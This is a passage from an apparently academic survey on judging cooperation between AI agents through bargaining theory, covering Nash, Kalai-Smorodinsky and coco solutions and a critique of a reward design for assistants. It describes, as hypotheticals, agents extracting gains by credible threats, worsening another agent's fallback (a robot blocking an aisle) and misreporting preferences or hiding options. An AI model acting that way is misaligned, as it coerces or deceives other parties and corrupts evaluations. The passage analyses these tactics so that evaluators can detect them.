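A different problem arises when the parties disagree about what is likely to happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers an AI system that acts for two owners. In its example, Alice and Bob have a robot that is about to divide a cake. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Suppose the whole cake is worth 100 to either of them, and half is worth 50. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 90 by their own estimate, compared with 50 from an equal split. Both prefer the bet, so the equal split is not Pareto-optimal before anyone sees the cake.

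Critch and Russell assign a utility of 30 to a whole cake and 20 to half, so either owner would rather have half for certain than an even chance of the whole. Both still prefer the bet, because each expects 27 from it. But a robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, the robot always gives Bob the whole cake. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it always splits the cake, and above 2/3 it always gives Alice the whole. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it may choose either neighbouring option, but one owner still gets no more than 20. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities.

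Critch and Russell prove a more general theorem, in which the weights change over time. The AI estimates each owner's payoff using that owner's own beliefs, and multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the AI has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. A second, unrelated observation that she had also thought nine times as likely as Bob had would make it 81 times his. A plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when it works this way for some starting weights. If the owners share the same beliefs, the ratio between their weights never changes, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

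An AI that two companies or countries own jointly would therefore come to favour whichever owner had made better predictions, and might end up almost ignoring the other. Each could accept this in advance because each expects to be right. Critch and Russell think such plans would make joint ownership more attractive, and Critch's main motive was to give rival countries an alternative to racing to build separate systems. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the owners would have to keep to the agreement once it was clear whose predictions were better. A country that had lost most of its influence over a powerful AI would have a strong reason to break it.

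Mongin calls this kind of consensus "spurious unanimity" and objects to counting it as agreement. He imagines a poor country whose inhabitants all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring in enough goods and people to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to carry too little traffic to disturb it. Mongin argues that their shared preference gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge, since they want it for contradictory reasons.

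Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, separate differences in taste from differences in belief. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, they can swap fruit and both gain, and neither is mistaken. If two people bet on the price of oil because they expect different prices, the mathematics is the same, but they can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues would count a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief. The cake bet fails this test because, with payoffs of 30 and 20, Alice prefers the bet only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it's below 1/3. The test does allow an investor to finance a start-up whose founder is much more optimistic, provided both would also want the deal if the investor shared the founder's optimism.

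*Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives an example in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Suppose they are fighting over land worth 100, each is 90% sure of victory, and war costs each side 20. Each expects 70 from fighting and 50 from dividing the land, so war is a Pareto improvement judged by their own expectations. Whoever wins, they end up with a total of 60 instead of 100.

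Refusing such bets also has a drawback, because the AI overrides a choice that both its owners want to make. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the single-belief test may be too narrow for people who don't attach a definite probability to every event. The test also misses some bad bets. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Both draw white. Each assumes that the other probably drew black, so both think that exactly one white ball was drawn. An observer who hears both opinions can work out that there were two. If the two people asked a shared AI to bet their money on exactly one, the bet would pass the test because they hold the same belief, but they would certainly lose.

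An AI in the observer's position should tell its owners what it has worked out before it places any bets for them. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so it is a better guide to disagreements that remain after discussion than to those that discussion would resolve. Critch and Russell call for further work on helping owners share information.

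### Agents that pass the test

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome. An agent that always cooperates therefore guarantees an efficient result, with payoffs of (3, 3) if its partner cooperates and (0, 5) if its partner defects. An agent that always defects does just as well by this standard, as long as its partners always cooperate. An agent that punishes defectors by defecting in return does worse, because its punishments produce rounds of (1, 1), even if the threat of punishment keeps other agents cooperating. In the concert game, an agent that insists on Bach achieves an efficient outcome whenever its partner gives in.

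Efficiency is also a crude score, since a pair of agents that narrowly misses the frontier fails just like a pair that gets nothing. Researchers can measure the distance to the frontier instead, but to get one number for both agents, they again need to compare the agents' units.

Pareto efficiency as a standard favours research into gains that agents overlook or can't secure. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that a fully competent cooperator must find the changes that would bring the whole group to the Pareto frontier. One of their examples is a driver who would let another car into the lane if its driver could commit to continuing across it. They also ask whether a navigation app could find better routes than drivers get by each planning alone, while giving them all a reason to keep using it. Research on safe Pareto improvements similarly looks for ways to change how agents bargain without leaving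 any of them worse off.

People who disagree about fairness can all support research on helping agents reach Pareto-efficient outcomes, because nobody has to end up worse off. But Pareto efficiency doesn't determine which efficient outcome the agents should choose. Bargaining solutions are rules for making that choice.

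## What should the gains from cooperation be measured against?

Most bargaining solutions start from how much each agent gains by agreeing, so applying them requires specifying what each agent would get without an agreement. Those payoffs are the disagreement point, and each agent's payoff there is its fallback. In the concert game, both fallbacks were 0.

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement with the largest product of gains, now called the Nash product, and derived this rule from a short list of axioms. Suppose a shared coin again sends both friends to Bach with probability *p*, and their fallbacks are *d*₁ and *d*₂. Their gains are then 2 + 2*p* − *d*₁ and 2 − *p* − *d*₂, and the product is largest when *p* = 1/2 + *d*₁/4 − *d*₂/2.

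| Fallbacks | Chance of Bach | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) | 3/4 | (3.5, 1.25) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 2) |

Agent 1's fallback might be 1 because another friend has offered to take it to a film. The offer raises agent 1's expected payoff from 3 to 3.5, even though it never sees the film. A fallback of 1 for agent 2 would likewise raise agent 2's expected payoff by half a point, but it would lower agent 1's by a whole point, because shifting the coin towards Stravinsky takes two points from agent 1 for every point it gives agent 2.

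Fallbacks don't affect how the sum ranks the outcomes, but they do affect the result of the egalitarian rule if we apply it to gains. With fallbacks of (1, 0), the friends go to Bach with probability one-third instead of always going to Stravinsky, and each gains 1.67 on average.

### What the agents would get without a deal

One baseline is the status quo, meaning what the agents have before they negotiate. If two AI agents already share a network or a warehouse, an evaluator can record what each earns under its current policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Agents that have never met have no such record. The status quo also includes the results of earlier actions, so if a country seized land last year, that land counts as part of its baseline.

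Clifton (2020) suggests other baselines in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk on preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems. He sketches a procedure in which two agents, or the people overseeing them, simulate the policies they could deploy and agree on a welfare function to maximise together. Each agent then punishes the other if it departs from the agreed policies. Three of the four welfare functions he lists subtract a disagreement value from each agent's expected reward. He suggests setting this value at the agent's security level or at what it would earn if both agents learned independently.

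An agent's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. A developer would compute it by finding the policy that does best against a partner trained only to minimise the agent's reward. In the concert game, an agent that always picks the same concert cannot guarantee itself any payoff, because a hostile partner would go to the other one. If agent 1 instead chooses Bach at random one time in three, without revealing its choice, its expected payoff is 1.33 wherever agent 2 goes. Agent 2 can guarantee itself an expected 0.67 by choosing Bach two times in three in the same way. When gains are measured from these security levels, the fair coin still has the highest Nash product.

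Another baseline is a non-cooperative equilibrium. The concert game has three: both go to Bach, both go to Stravinsky, or each chooses at random, with agent 1 picking Bach with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 1/3. In the random equilibrium, they meet with probability 4/9, and their expected payoffs are again (1.33, 0.67). If we start from the equilibrium where both go to Bach, agent 1 already has its best outcome, so there is nothing left to bargain over. The same is true for agent 2 if we start from the equilibrium where both go to Stravinsky.

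Clifton faces this difficulty in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 10. Clifton uses the game to model agents that can commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up a prize. Each could instead commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. To know whether this milder commitment is worth making, an agent has to know what it could expect from the original game, which also has three equilibria. Clifton thinks it may be reasonable to use the equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. With the payoffs above, each driver then goes straight one time in ten and expects to lose 0.1. This baseline treats the drivers alike, but a driver who is sure that the other will swerve has no reason to accept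 it.

The independent-learning baseline is based on what learning agents actually do, so the developer doesn't have to choose an equilibrium. The developer trains each agent to maximise its own reward, treating the other as part of its surroundings, and averages the results over many training runs. Suppose that pairs of learners in the concert game settle on Bach in 60% of runs and Stravinsky in the rest. When agents from different runs play each other, their expected payoffs are about 1.76 and 0.68. Maximising the Nash product with these payoffs as the fallback gives Bach a 60% chance, and it would reproduce any other percentage in the same way. The result therefore reflects only the habits that the agents acquired in training, even though it looks like a fair compromise, and those habits may depend on the learning algorithm or starting conditions that the developer chose.

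### Choosing threats before bargaining

The remaining candidate is what the agents would get if they carried out their threats. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten distinguished fixed threats, where the situation itself determines what happens without an agreement, from variable threats, where each party can commit itself to some form of retaliation. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to variable threats. The model, which *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) restates, has these steps:

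1. Each party chooses a threat.
2. Knowing both threats, each party demands a payoff.
3. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

The parties expect their demands to settle where the product of their gains is largest, so each chooses its threat to influence that result. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains, the disagreement point is then an equilibrium in which neither party could improve its final payoff by changing its threat. Nash proved that this point exists and is unique in his two-player game.

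In the concert game, agent 1's payoff after bargaining is 3 + *d*₁/2 − *d*₂, so agent 1 gains from raising its own fallback payoff, *d*₁, and gains twice as much from lowering agent 2's, *d*₂, by the same amount. Its best threat is to go to Bach whatever happens, and agent 2's best threat is to go to Stravinsky. Carrying out both threats would give (0, 0), so the agents agree on the fair coin flip.

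Now suppose that agent 1 can threaten to spoil the evening, which would leave each agent at −1. The Nash product is then largest at (3.5, 1.25), the same point as when agent 1 had another friend to go out with. Agent 1 gains half a point from being able to hurt agent 2, even though doing so would hurt agent 1 too. Agent 1 benefits from such a threat whenever it would hurt agent 2 more than half as much as it would hurt agent 1. Agent 2 would benefit only from a threat that would hurt agent 1 more than twice as much as it would hurt agent 2.

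The model only works if the parties are bound to carry out their threats. Otherwise, once agent 2 refuses, agent 1 has no reason to spoil its own evening by carrying out its threat, and agent 2 can work this out in advance. Clifton therefore treats the ability to make credible commitments as central to how AI systems will bargain. Such systems might be able to inspect one another's code, or rewrite their own so that they can't back down. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is then much less of a problem.

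### The coco value

The theory of variable threats becomes much simpler if the agents can pay each other and a unit is worth the same to both. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that the main solutions, including those of Nash and Selten, then coincide for any two-player game without private information. The paper calls this shared solution the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Each agent starts with half of the largest available total. The split is then adjusted using a hypothetical second game, in which each agent tries only to get ahead and receives half the difference between its own original payoff and the other's. The agent that would win this second game receives its winnings from the other.

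In the concert game the largest total is 5, so each agent starts with half, 2.5. Agent 1 could do better than agent 2 only if both went to Bach, and agent 2 can prevent that by going to Stravinsky, so the shares stay at 2.5 each. This is the same split as when both went to Bach and agent 1 paid agent 2 £15. If agent 2's payoffs were tripled, agent 2 would pay agent 1.

Kalai and Kalai give an example where the agents' positions are less equal. Two hot-dog sellers must each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. If both pick the same place, they split the customers. The first seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2. Together they earn the most, 40 + 200 = $240 a day, when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. An equal split would give each $120. If each instead tried to get ahead of the other,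 both would go to the beach and earn $50 and $100, a difference of $50. The first seller therefore gives up half of that difference, $25, which leaves $95 for the first and $145 for the second. The second seller reaches this split by paying the first $55 a day to stay at the airport.

*Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) shows that a computer can find the coco value efficiently, which makes it a practical baseline for software agents in small games, but the value is defined only for two players. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) adapts the idea to games with many steps. At each step, the method specifies a joint action and payments between agents that add up to zero.

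The coco value counts a threat only if it would hurt the other agent more than the one making it. Kalai and Kalai compare it with a common alternative that starts from each agent's security level, the payoff it can guarantee against a partner who will do anything to hurt it, and splits the remaining gain equally. Suppose that player 1 can either leave both players with 2 or reduce player 2's payoff to 0. If player 1 would still get 2 from the second action, both methods give player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1. If the second action would instead cause player 1 a huge loss, the coco value gives each player 2, but the alternative still gives (3, 1). Using security levels as the baseline therefore rewards an agent for threats that would be ruinous to carry out.

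### Paying agents for the harm they could do

In Clifton's example of a threat, carrying out the threat would cost the target 10 and the threatener 2, and both get 0 if there is no threat. Suppose these payoffs are in pounds. The two have nothing to cooperate on, yet the coco value has the target paying the threatener £4. Using security levels as the baseline raises the payment to £5. Only the status quo baseline, where both have 0, implies that the target should pay nothing.

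Philosophers had this argument soon after Nash's paper. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), R. B. Braithwaite imagined Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, who live in neighbouring flats with thin walls and can practise only during the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone. If they can't agree, Matthew would rather they both played than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite used his own method of arbitration, not Nash's, and concluded that Matthew should have 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke 17. Matthew gets more because he minds the noise of both playing less than Luke does. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that giving to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice.

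David Gauthier, who also based morality on bargaining, tried to keep threats out of the starting point. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he adapted a proviso from John Locke's account of property that forbids people to improve their own position by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. In the concert game, agent 2 would get 0 if agent 1 didn't exist, so Gauthier's baseline excludes the threat to spoil the evening. It allows agent 1's invitation to a film, which takes nothing from agent 2. Nash's formula gives (3.5, 1.25) in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Gauthier's test is less helpful for Luke and Matthew, since each would be best off if the other had never moved in, and they can't both have that as a fallback.

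Ownership can matter as much as the ability to hurt the other party. Kalai and Kalai describe two neighbours who share a lawn. If one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. The coco value has the second pay the first 2, so that each ends up with 3. This stays the same if the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks, which Kalai and Kalai count as an advantage, because otherwise each would want to break their own sprinkler first. But the same payoffs could describe someone who owns a lawn and a neighbour who enjoys looking at it. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that it may then seem unfair for the owner to demand payment for watering their own grass. An AI agent given only the payoff table could not tell these situations apart.

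### What parties can get alone

A common defence of measuring gains against real fallbacks is that no one will accept less than they could get alone. If watching its film alone were worth 3.2 to agent 1, it would turn down a fair coin flip worth 3, and both friends would lose the gains from going together. A baseline that ignored the film would therefore be useless in practice, even if it were fair.

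This defence justifies only a minimum payoff for each party, but the Nash product requires more. When agent 1's film is worth 1, the fair coin already gives it 3, so it has no reason to walk away, yet the Nash product still moves half a point in its favour. Ray and Vohra (2024) use this difference in bargaining among several parties, where a subgroup could leave and make its own deal. Their solution subtracts the disagreement point from everyone's payoff but treats these outside deals only as limits that the final agreement must respect.

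Agent 1 could reply that it has less to lose if the talks fail, so it can hold out for more. This reasoning is a good way to predict what a tough negotiator will get. A company that sends an agent into a negotiation needs such predictions, but an evaluator who wants to know which agents cooperate well doesn't have to treat the tougher agent's share as deserved.

The defence also doesn't extend to threats. An agent that threatens to spoil the evening would be worse off carrying out the threat than going to Bach alone, so it can't claim to be asking only for what it could get without a deal. Gauthier adds that coerced agreements don't last. He imagines slave owners who offer to free their slaves if they go on serving willingly. Both sides gain, since the owners save the cost of coercion and the slaves escape the whip, but once the owners have given up their power, the former slaves have no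 reason to keep serving. This argument is weaker for software if a program can bind itself permanently to an agreement. Whether agreements reached under threat should count as cooperation at all is a separate question about procedure.

### Making the fallback worse

An agent that can influence the baseline can improve its score. Stastny and colleagues measure cooperation between learning agents by how far they get from the disagreement point towards the best achievable result. They calculate this for several welfare functions and keep the highest score, but the sum alone is enough to show the effect. Suppose two agents in the concert game average a total of 3 out of a possible 5.

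| Baseline | Total at the baseline | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random equilibrium (1.33, 0.67) | 2 | 33% |
| Different concerts (0, 0) | 0 | 60% |
| Agent 1 spoils the evening (−1, −1) | −2 | 71% |

The agents behave no better in the last row than in the first. Stastny and colleagues measure gains from (0, 0), which the agents can't change, so they can't manipulate the comparison this way. They can do so more easily when an evaluator measures from whatever would have happened without a deal. When agent 1's threat moves the agreement from (3, 1.5) to (3.5, 1.25), the total gain over this fallback rises from 4.5 to 6.75. Only 0.25 of that increase comes from a larger total payoff, and the other 2 points come from the worse fallback.

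The same thing can happen without an explicit threat. Suppose a warehouse robot blocks another robot's path by parking across an aisle, then agrees to move in return for priority at the charging station. An evaluation that starts with the negotiation would record a successful deal, because both robots are better off than they were with the aisle blocked. But the second robot has lost its place in the charging queue and gained nothing compared with its position before the first robot parked there.

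An evaluator can catch this by fixing the baseline before the robots act. In a simulation, the evaluator can apply Gauthier's test directly by removing the first robot and recording how the second one does. Without the first robot the aisle would have stayed clear, so the deal no longer looks like a gain for the second. The test doesn't work for the charger, because each robot would have it to itself if the other were gone. Any way of sharing it would count as a loss for both. The evaluator has to start from a default arrangement instead, such as taking turns, which suits one robot better than the other if their batteries drain at different rates.

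## Which rule should split the gains?

Once an evaluator has set the fallbacks, a bargaining solution picks one of the available agreements. The agents' payoffs from an agreement are *u*₁ and *u*₂, and their fallbacks are *d*₁ and *d*₂. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also uses *m*₁ and *m*₂, the most each agent could get without pushing the other below its fallback.

| Rule | Agreement it picks | In the concert game |
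|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂) | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Efficient agreement where (*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂) | (3, 1.5) |
| Egalitarian | Largest equal gains, *u*₁ − *d*₁ = *u*₂ − *d*₂ | (2, 2) |
| Utilitarian | Largest *u*₁ + *u*₂ | (4, 1) |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the concert game, agent 1 could gain at most 4 and agent 2 at most 2. The fair coin gives each agent three-quarters of its maximum, so this rule gives the same result as Nash's.

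### Why Nash multiplied the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational bargainers should expect to gain if they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. He required the answer to meet four conditions, or axioms:

1. Efficiency: no available agreement is better for both.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the agents' payoffs leaves the set of possible agreements unchanged, both gain equally.
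3. Independence of payoff scale: multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement is chosen.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement remains available, it is still the one chosen.

Efficiency reflects each bargainer's wish to get as much as possible, and symmetry reflects their equal skill. The third axiom is needed because utilities have no fixed unit. Nash justifies the fourth by imagining two people who would choose a certain bargain from many options. They should be willing to promise each other not to pursue some of the other options, which would leave them with the smaller problem.

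In the concert game, the first three axioms are enough to determine the split. Doubling agent 2's payoffs turns the concerts into (4, 2) and (2, 4). This game is symmetric, so the agents must gain equally, and the efficient way to do that is to toss a fair coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 3. Undoing the doubling gives (3, 1.5). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree here because both meet these axioms.

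Most bargaining problems stay lopsided however we rescale them, so we need the fourth axiom to settle them. Take the agreement with the largest product of gains, and rescale the payoffs so that each agent gains exactly 1 from it. The gains from any other agreement then add up to at most 2. Suppose instead that one had gains of (1.8, 0.4). The agents could choose it with probability 10% and stay with (1, 1) otherwise, for expected gains of (1.08, 0.94). The product of these is about 1.015, which contradicts the assumption that the largest product is 1.

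We can now imagine a larger problem in which every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less is possible. It is symmetric, so the first two axioms select (1, 1). When we remove the agreements that aren't available in the actual problem, (1, 1) is still available, so the fourth axiom selects it there too. Undoing the rescaling multiplies every product by the same number, so the chosen agreement also has the largest product on the original scale.

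Nash illustrates the rule with two people who barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 in his units and Jack gains 5 in his. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise by 1, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. Giving up the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter. These fractions are the same in any units, but the total is meaningless because Nash treats both men's units as arbitrary.

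Nash presented his solution as what rational bargainers should expect, though he also called such agreements fair. In his later paper on threats, he derived a solution a second way, by modelling the negotiation itself as a game. Experiments with people haven't consistently supported his rule or its rivals as predictions. An evaluator who uses the Nash product to judge the quality of outcomes needs a further argument, because equal bargaining skill doesn't make the result good.

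### When better options leave someone worse off

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives axiom with a form of monotonicity, the idea that having more to share should hurt nobody. Nash's rule can violate this condition.

Suppose a second hall puts on the same Bach concert and agent 2 gets a better view there, so that going together is worth (4, 1.4). All the old options remain. The product is now largest, at 5.6, when they go to the new hall for certain, so agent 2 gets 1.4, less than the 1.5 it got from the fair coin in the original game. In that game, agent 2 lost 1 point when they switched from Stravinsky to Bach. Now it loses only 0.6, while agent 1 still gains 2, so the product is maximised by choosing Bach more often. If agent 2 knows that the Nash rule will apply, it has a reason not to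 mention the second hall.

Suppose a jazz club worth (0, 2.5) replaces the second hall. Agent 1 wouldn't enjoy it at all, and agent 2 would enjoy it more than either concert.

| Rule | Original game | Better Bach added (4, 1.4) | Jazz club added (0, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (3, 1.5) | (4, 1.4) | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (3, 1.5) | (3.25, 1.63) | (2.67, 1.67) |
| Egalitarian | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
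| Utilitarian | (4, 1) | (4, 1.4) | (4, 1) |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule lets both agents gain from the better Bach concert. But the jazz club raises the most that agent 2 could get from 2 to 2.5, so the rule lowers the chance of Bach from one-half to one-third. Agent 1 therefore loses a third of a point because of an option the friends never choose, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The rule is also monotonic only in a limited sense, since it protects both agents when the options improve without changing the most that either could get.

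The solutions in Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, avoid this by fixing the ratio of the agents' gains in advance. The egalitarian rule uses a ratio of one to one. A ratio of two to one would select the fair coin in the concert game, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does, but it would stay at two to one when the jazz club opened. Because the ratio is fixed, better options can only raise both agents' gains together.

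Requiring equal gains can be inefficient. If agent 1 valued Stravinsky at 3 instead of 2, the best equal gains would still be 2 each, and agent 1 would have to give up a point without any benefit to agent 2. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by requiring the result to be Pareto-optimal, which gives (3, 2). But the amended rule is no longer fully monotonic. If a third concert worth (2, 3) became available, the friends could get 2.5 each, and agent 1 would lose half a point.

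The table of axioms that Stastny and colleagues give credits both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules with monotonicity. With the qualifications added, it looks like this:

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Only if amended | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of payoff scale | Yes | Yes | No | No |
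| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | No | Limited | Yes, unless amended | No |

The utilitarian rule fails monotonicity because a new option with a higher total can be much worse for one agent. If agent 2 came to value Stravinsky at 3.5, the rule would switch to Stravinsky and agent 1's payoff would fall from 4 to 2.

Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend egalitarian solutions to larger groups, whose members can also form smaller coalitions. They prove that, given some other weak axioms, only these solutions are monotonic, meaning that better options never hurt anybody. Egalitarian solutions equalise gains in units that someone has judged comparable, so this guarantee requires comparing the agents' payoffs.

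The problem is less serious when the agents have more of the same thing to share. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) reports that if two agents divide a single good, increasing the amount hurts neither of them under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. Two agents splitting a fixed payment can therefore use either rule without this problem. It remains a concern for agents that search for new kinds of deals, because one of them may benefit from hiding what it finds.

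### Rich and poor bargainers

A rule that ignores payoff scales can't account for how much a gain matters to each party. Suppose a rich person and a poor person can share £100 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. An outsider judges each pound to be worth 1 to the rich person and 4 to the poor one.

| Rule | Rich person gets | Poor person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky | £50 | £50 |
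| Utilitarian | £0 | £100 |
| Egalitarian, equal gains | £80 | £20 |
| Egalitarian, help whoever is worse off overall | £0 | £100 |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would split the money equally whether a pound was worth 4 or 400 to the poor person. The egalitarian rule uses this information, but when applied to gains it favours the rich person, who needs four times as much money for the same benefit. It favours the poor person only when it compares how well off the two are overall, including what they had before. In the last row, the poor person gets the whole £100 because even then they would be worse off than the rich person.

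Poverty can also weaken a bargainer's position under the scale-free rules. Suppose the rich person judges gambles by their average payout, while the poor person finds £25 for certain as good as an even chance of £100. We can represent the poor person's preferences by the square root of the amount in pounds. The Nash rule then gives the poor person £33.33, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them £38.20. This is plausible as a prediction, since somebody who can't afford to leave with nothing will settle for less. But it is hard to defend as a standard of success, since the poor person gets less because they need the money more.

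Anyone who wants to help the needier party therefore has to compare the parties' payoffs and justify the comparison to whichever party it disadvantages. As with adding up rewards, this is easier for a single owner, such as a hospital that shares staff between its wards, than for two companies whose agents meet in a market. The scale-free rules are more practical for the companies, as long as nobody takes an equal split to mean that the money matters equally to both.

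### Training an assistant on a product

Designers of AI systems have begun to use the product as a training target. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* proposes proportional fairness, which maximises a product of payoffs, for multi-agent learning. In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a language-model assistant and its user. They train a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to maximise √(*UL*), where *U* is the user's welfare and *L* is what they call LLM welfare. The square root ranks any two answers in the same order as the product *UL*.

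Zhu and colleagues were motivated by assistants that often ask needless clarifying questions or reason at length when the user wants a short answer. They model a conversation as a game in which the user asks a vague or a detailed question, and the assistant answers, asks for clarification, or answers and adds a question of its own. In their example, a vague question with a direct answer gives both sides 1, while a detailed question with an answer and a follow-up gives both 3. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, but they also describe 3 as the most either side can get. If so, neither side would gain by leaving (3, 3), and the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. All the bargaining rules above give (3, 3), so the example doesn't show why a designer would choose a product over the other rules.

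Zhu and colleagues give separate reasons for the product. They want a score that treats the two sides alike, rises whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose, and falls to zero if either side gets zero. The sum fails the last condition. The square root of the product meets all three, but so does the harmonic mean, 2*UL*/(*U* + *L*). Nash's scale axiom would exclude the harmonic mean, but Zhu and colleagues don't rely on it, and they need it less because they set both scales themselves.

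They calculate the two kinds of welfare as weighted averages:

| Component | Weight in user welfare | Weight in LLM welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning, so less waiting | 0.3 | – |
| Correct output format | – | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | – | 0.2 |

The last two components refer to the reasoning that the model must write before it replies. It has to fill in a table of both sides' payoffs for each combination of question and answer, analyse the table, and put each step between the right tags. "LLM welfare" is therefore mostly a grade for following the developers' specifications. It doesn't measure what the model wants, or whether the model has any welfare. The product appears only in the reward, because the training prompt instructs the model to choose the cell of its table with the largest sum.

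Zhu and colleagues compared this reward with three others, on mathematics problems, writing requests, ambiguous questions and potentially harmful requests. Averaging their results over the four tasks gives:

| Model trained to maximise | User welfare | LLM welfare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| User welfare only | 0.584 | 0.531 | 1.115 |
| LLM welfare only | 0.414 | 0.782 | 1.196 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.482 | 0.752 | 1.234 |
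| Square root of the product | 0.540 | 0.751 | 1.291 |

The model trained on the product scored on average 7.2% higher on √(*UL*) than the best alternative, as expected, since it was the only one trained for that score. On all four tasks, it also achieved a higher sum than the model trained on the sum. That couldn't have happened if training had fully maximised the sum. The product may therefore be easier for a model to learn from, but that wouldn't make it a better standard for judging outcomes.

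Users did best on average when the model was trained for their welfare alone. That model used the required format in only 8 to 20% of its answers, depending on the task, which lowered its LLM welfare but made little difference to users. Three people rated their satisfaction with answers from 1 to 5. The model trained on the product averaged 4.15, and a model trained only to imitate good examples averaged 3.73. They didn't rate the models trained on the other rewards, so we can't tell from their ratings whether training on the product serves users better than training on the sum.

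Zhu and colleagues also show that a provider can change the assistant's behaviour by editing the payoff table before the model replies. When they subtracted a penalty for longer conversations from the user's payoffs, the model answered directly instead of asking for clarification. They acknowledge that a provider could edit the table to favour itself, but consider the product of user and LLM welfare a safeguard because it is zero when the user gets nothing. The safeguard is weak, since a user welfare of 0.25 and an LLM welfare of 1 give the same product as 0.5 for each.

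### What researchers would have to solve

An agent meets the standard of a bargaining solution if it proposes the agreement that the rule selects and accepts that agreement when others propose it. An agent that insists on Bach fails this test under the Nash rule, even when its partner gives in and the outcome is efficient. This standard is a reason to research how agents can agree on a rule and on the fallbacks before they negotiate, because agents that follow different rules may reach no agreement.

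It is also a reason to research how to get agents to report their preferences honestly. In the concert game, agent 2 could claim that Bach is worth only 0.5 to it. The Nash rule would then lower the chance of Bach to one-sixth, and agent 2's true expected payoff would rise from 1.5 to 1.83. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, agent 2 could falsely claim to love jazz.

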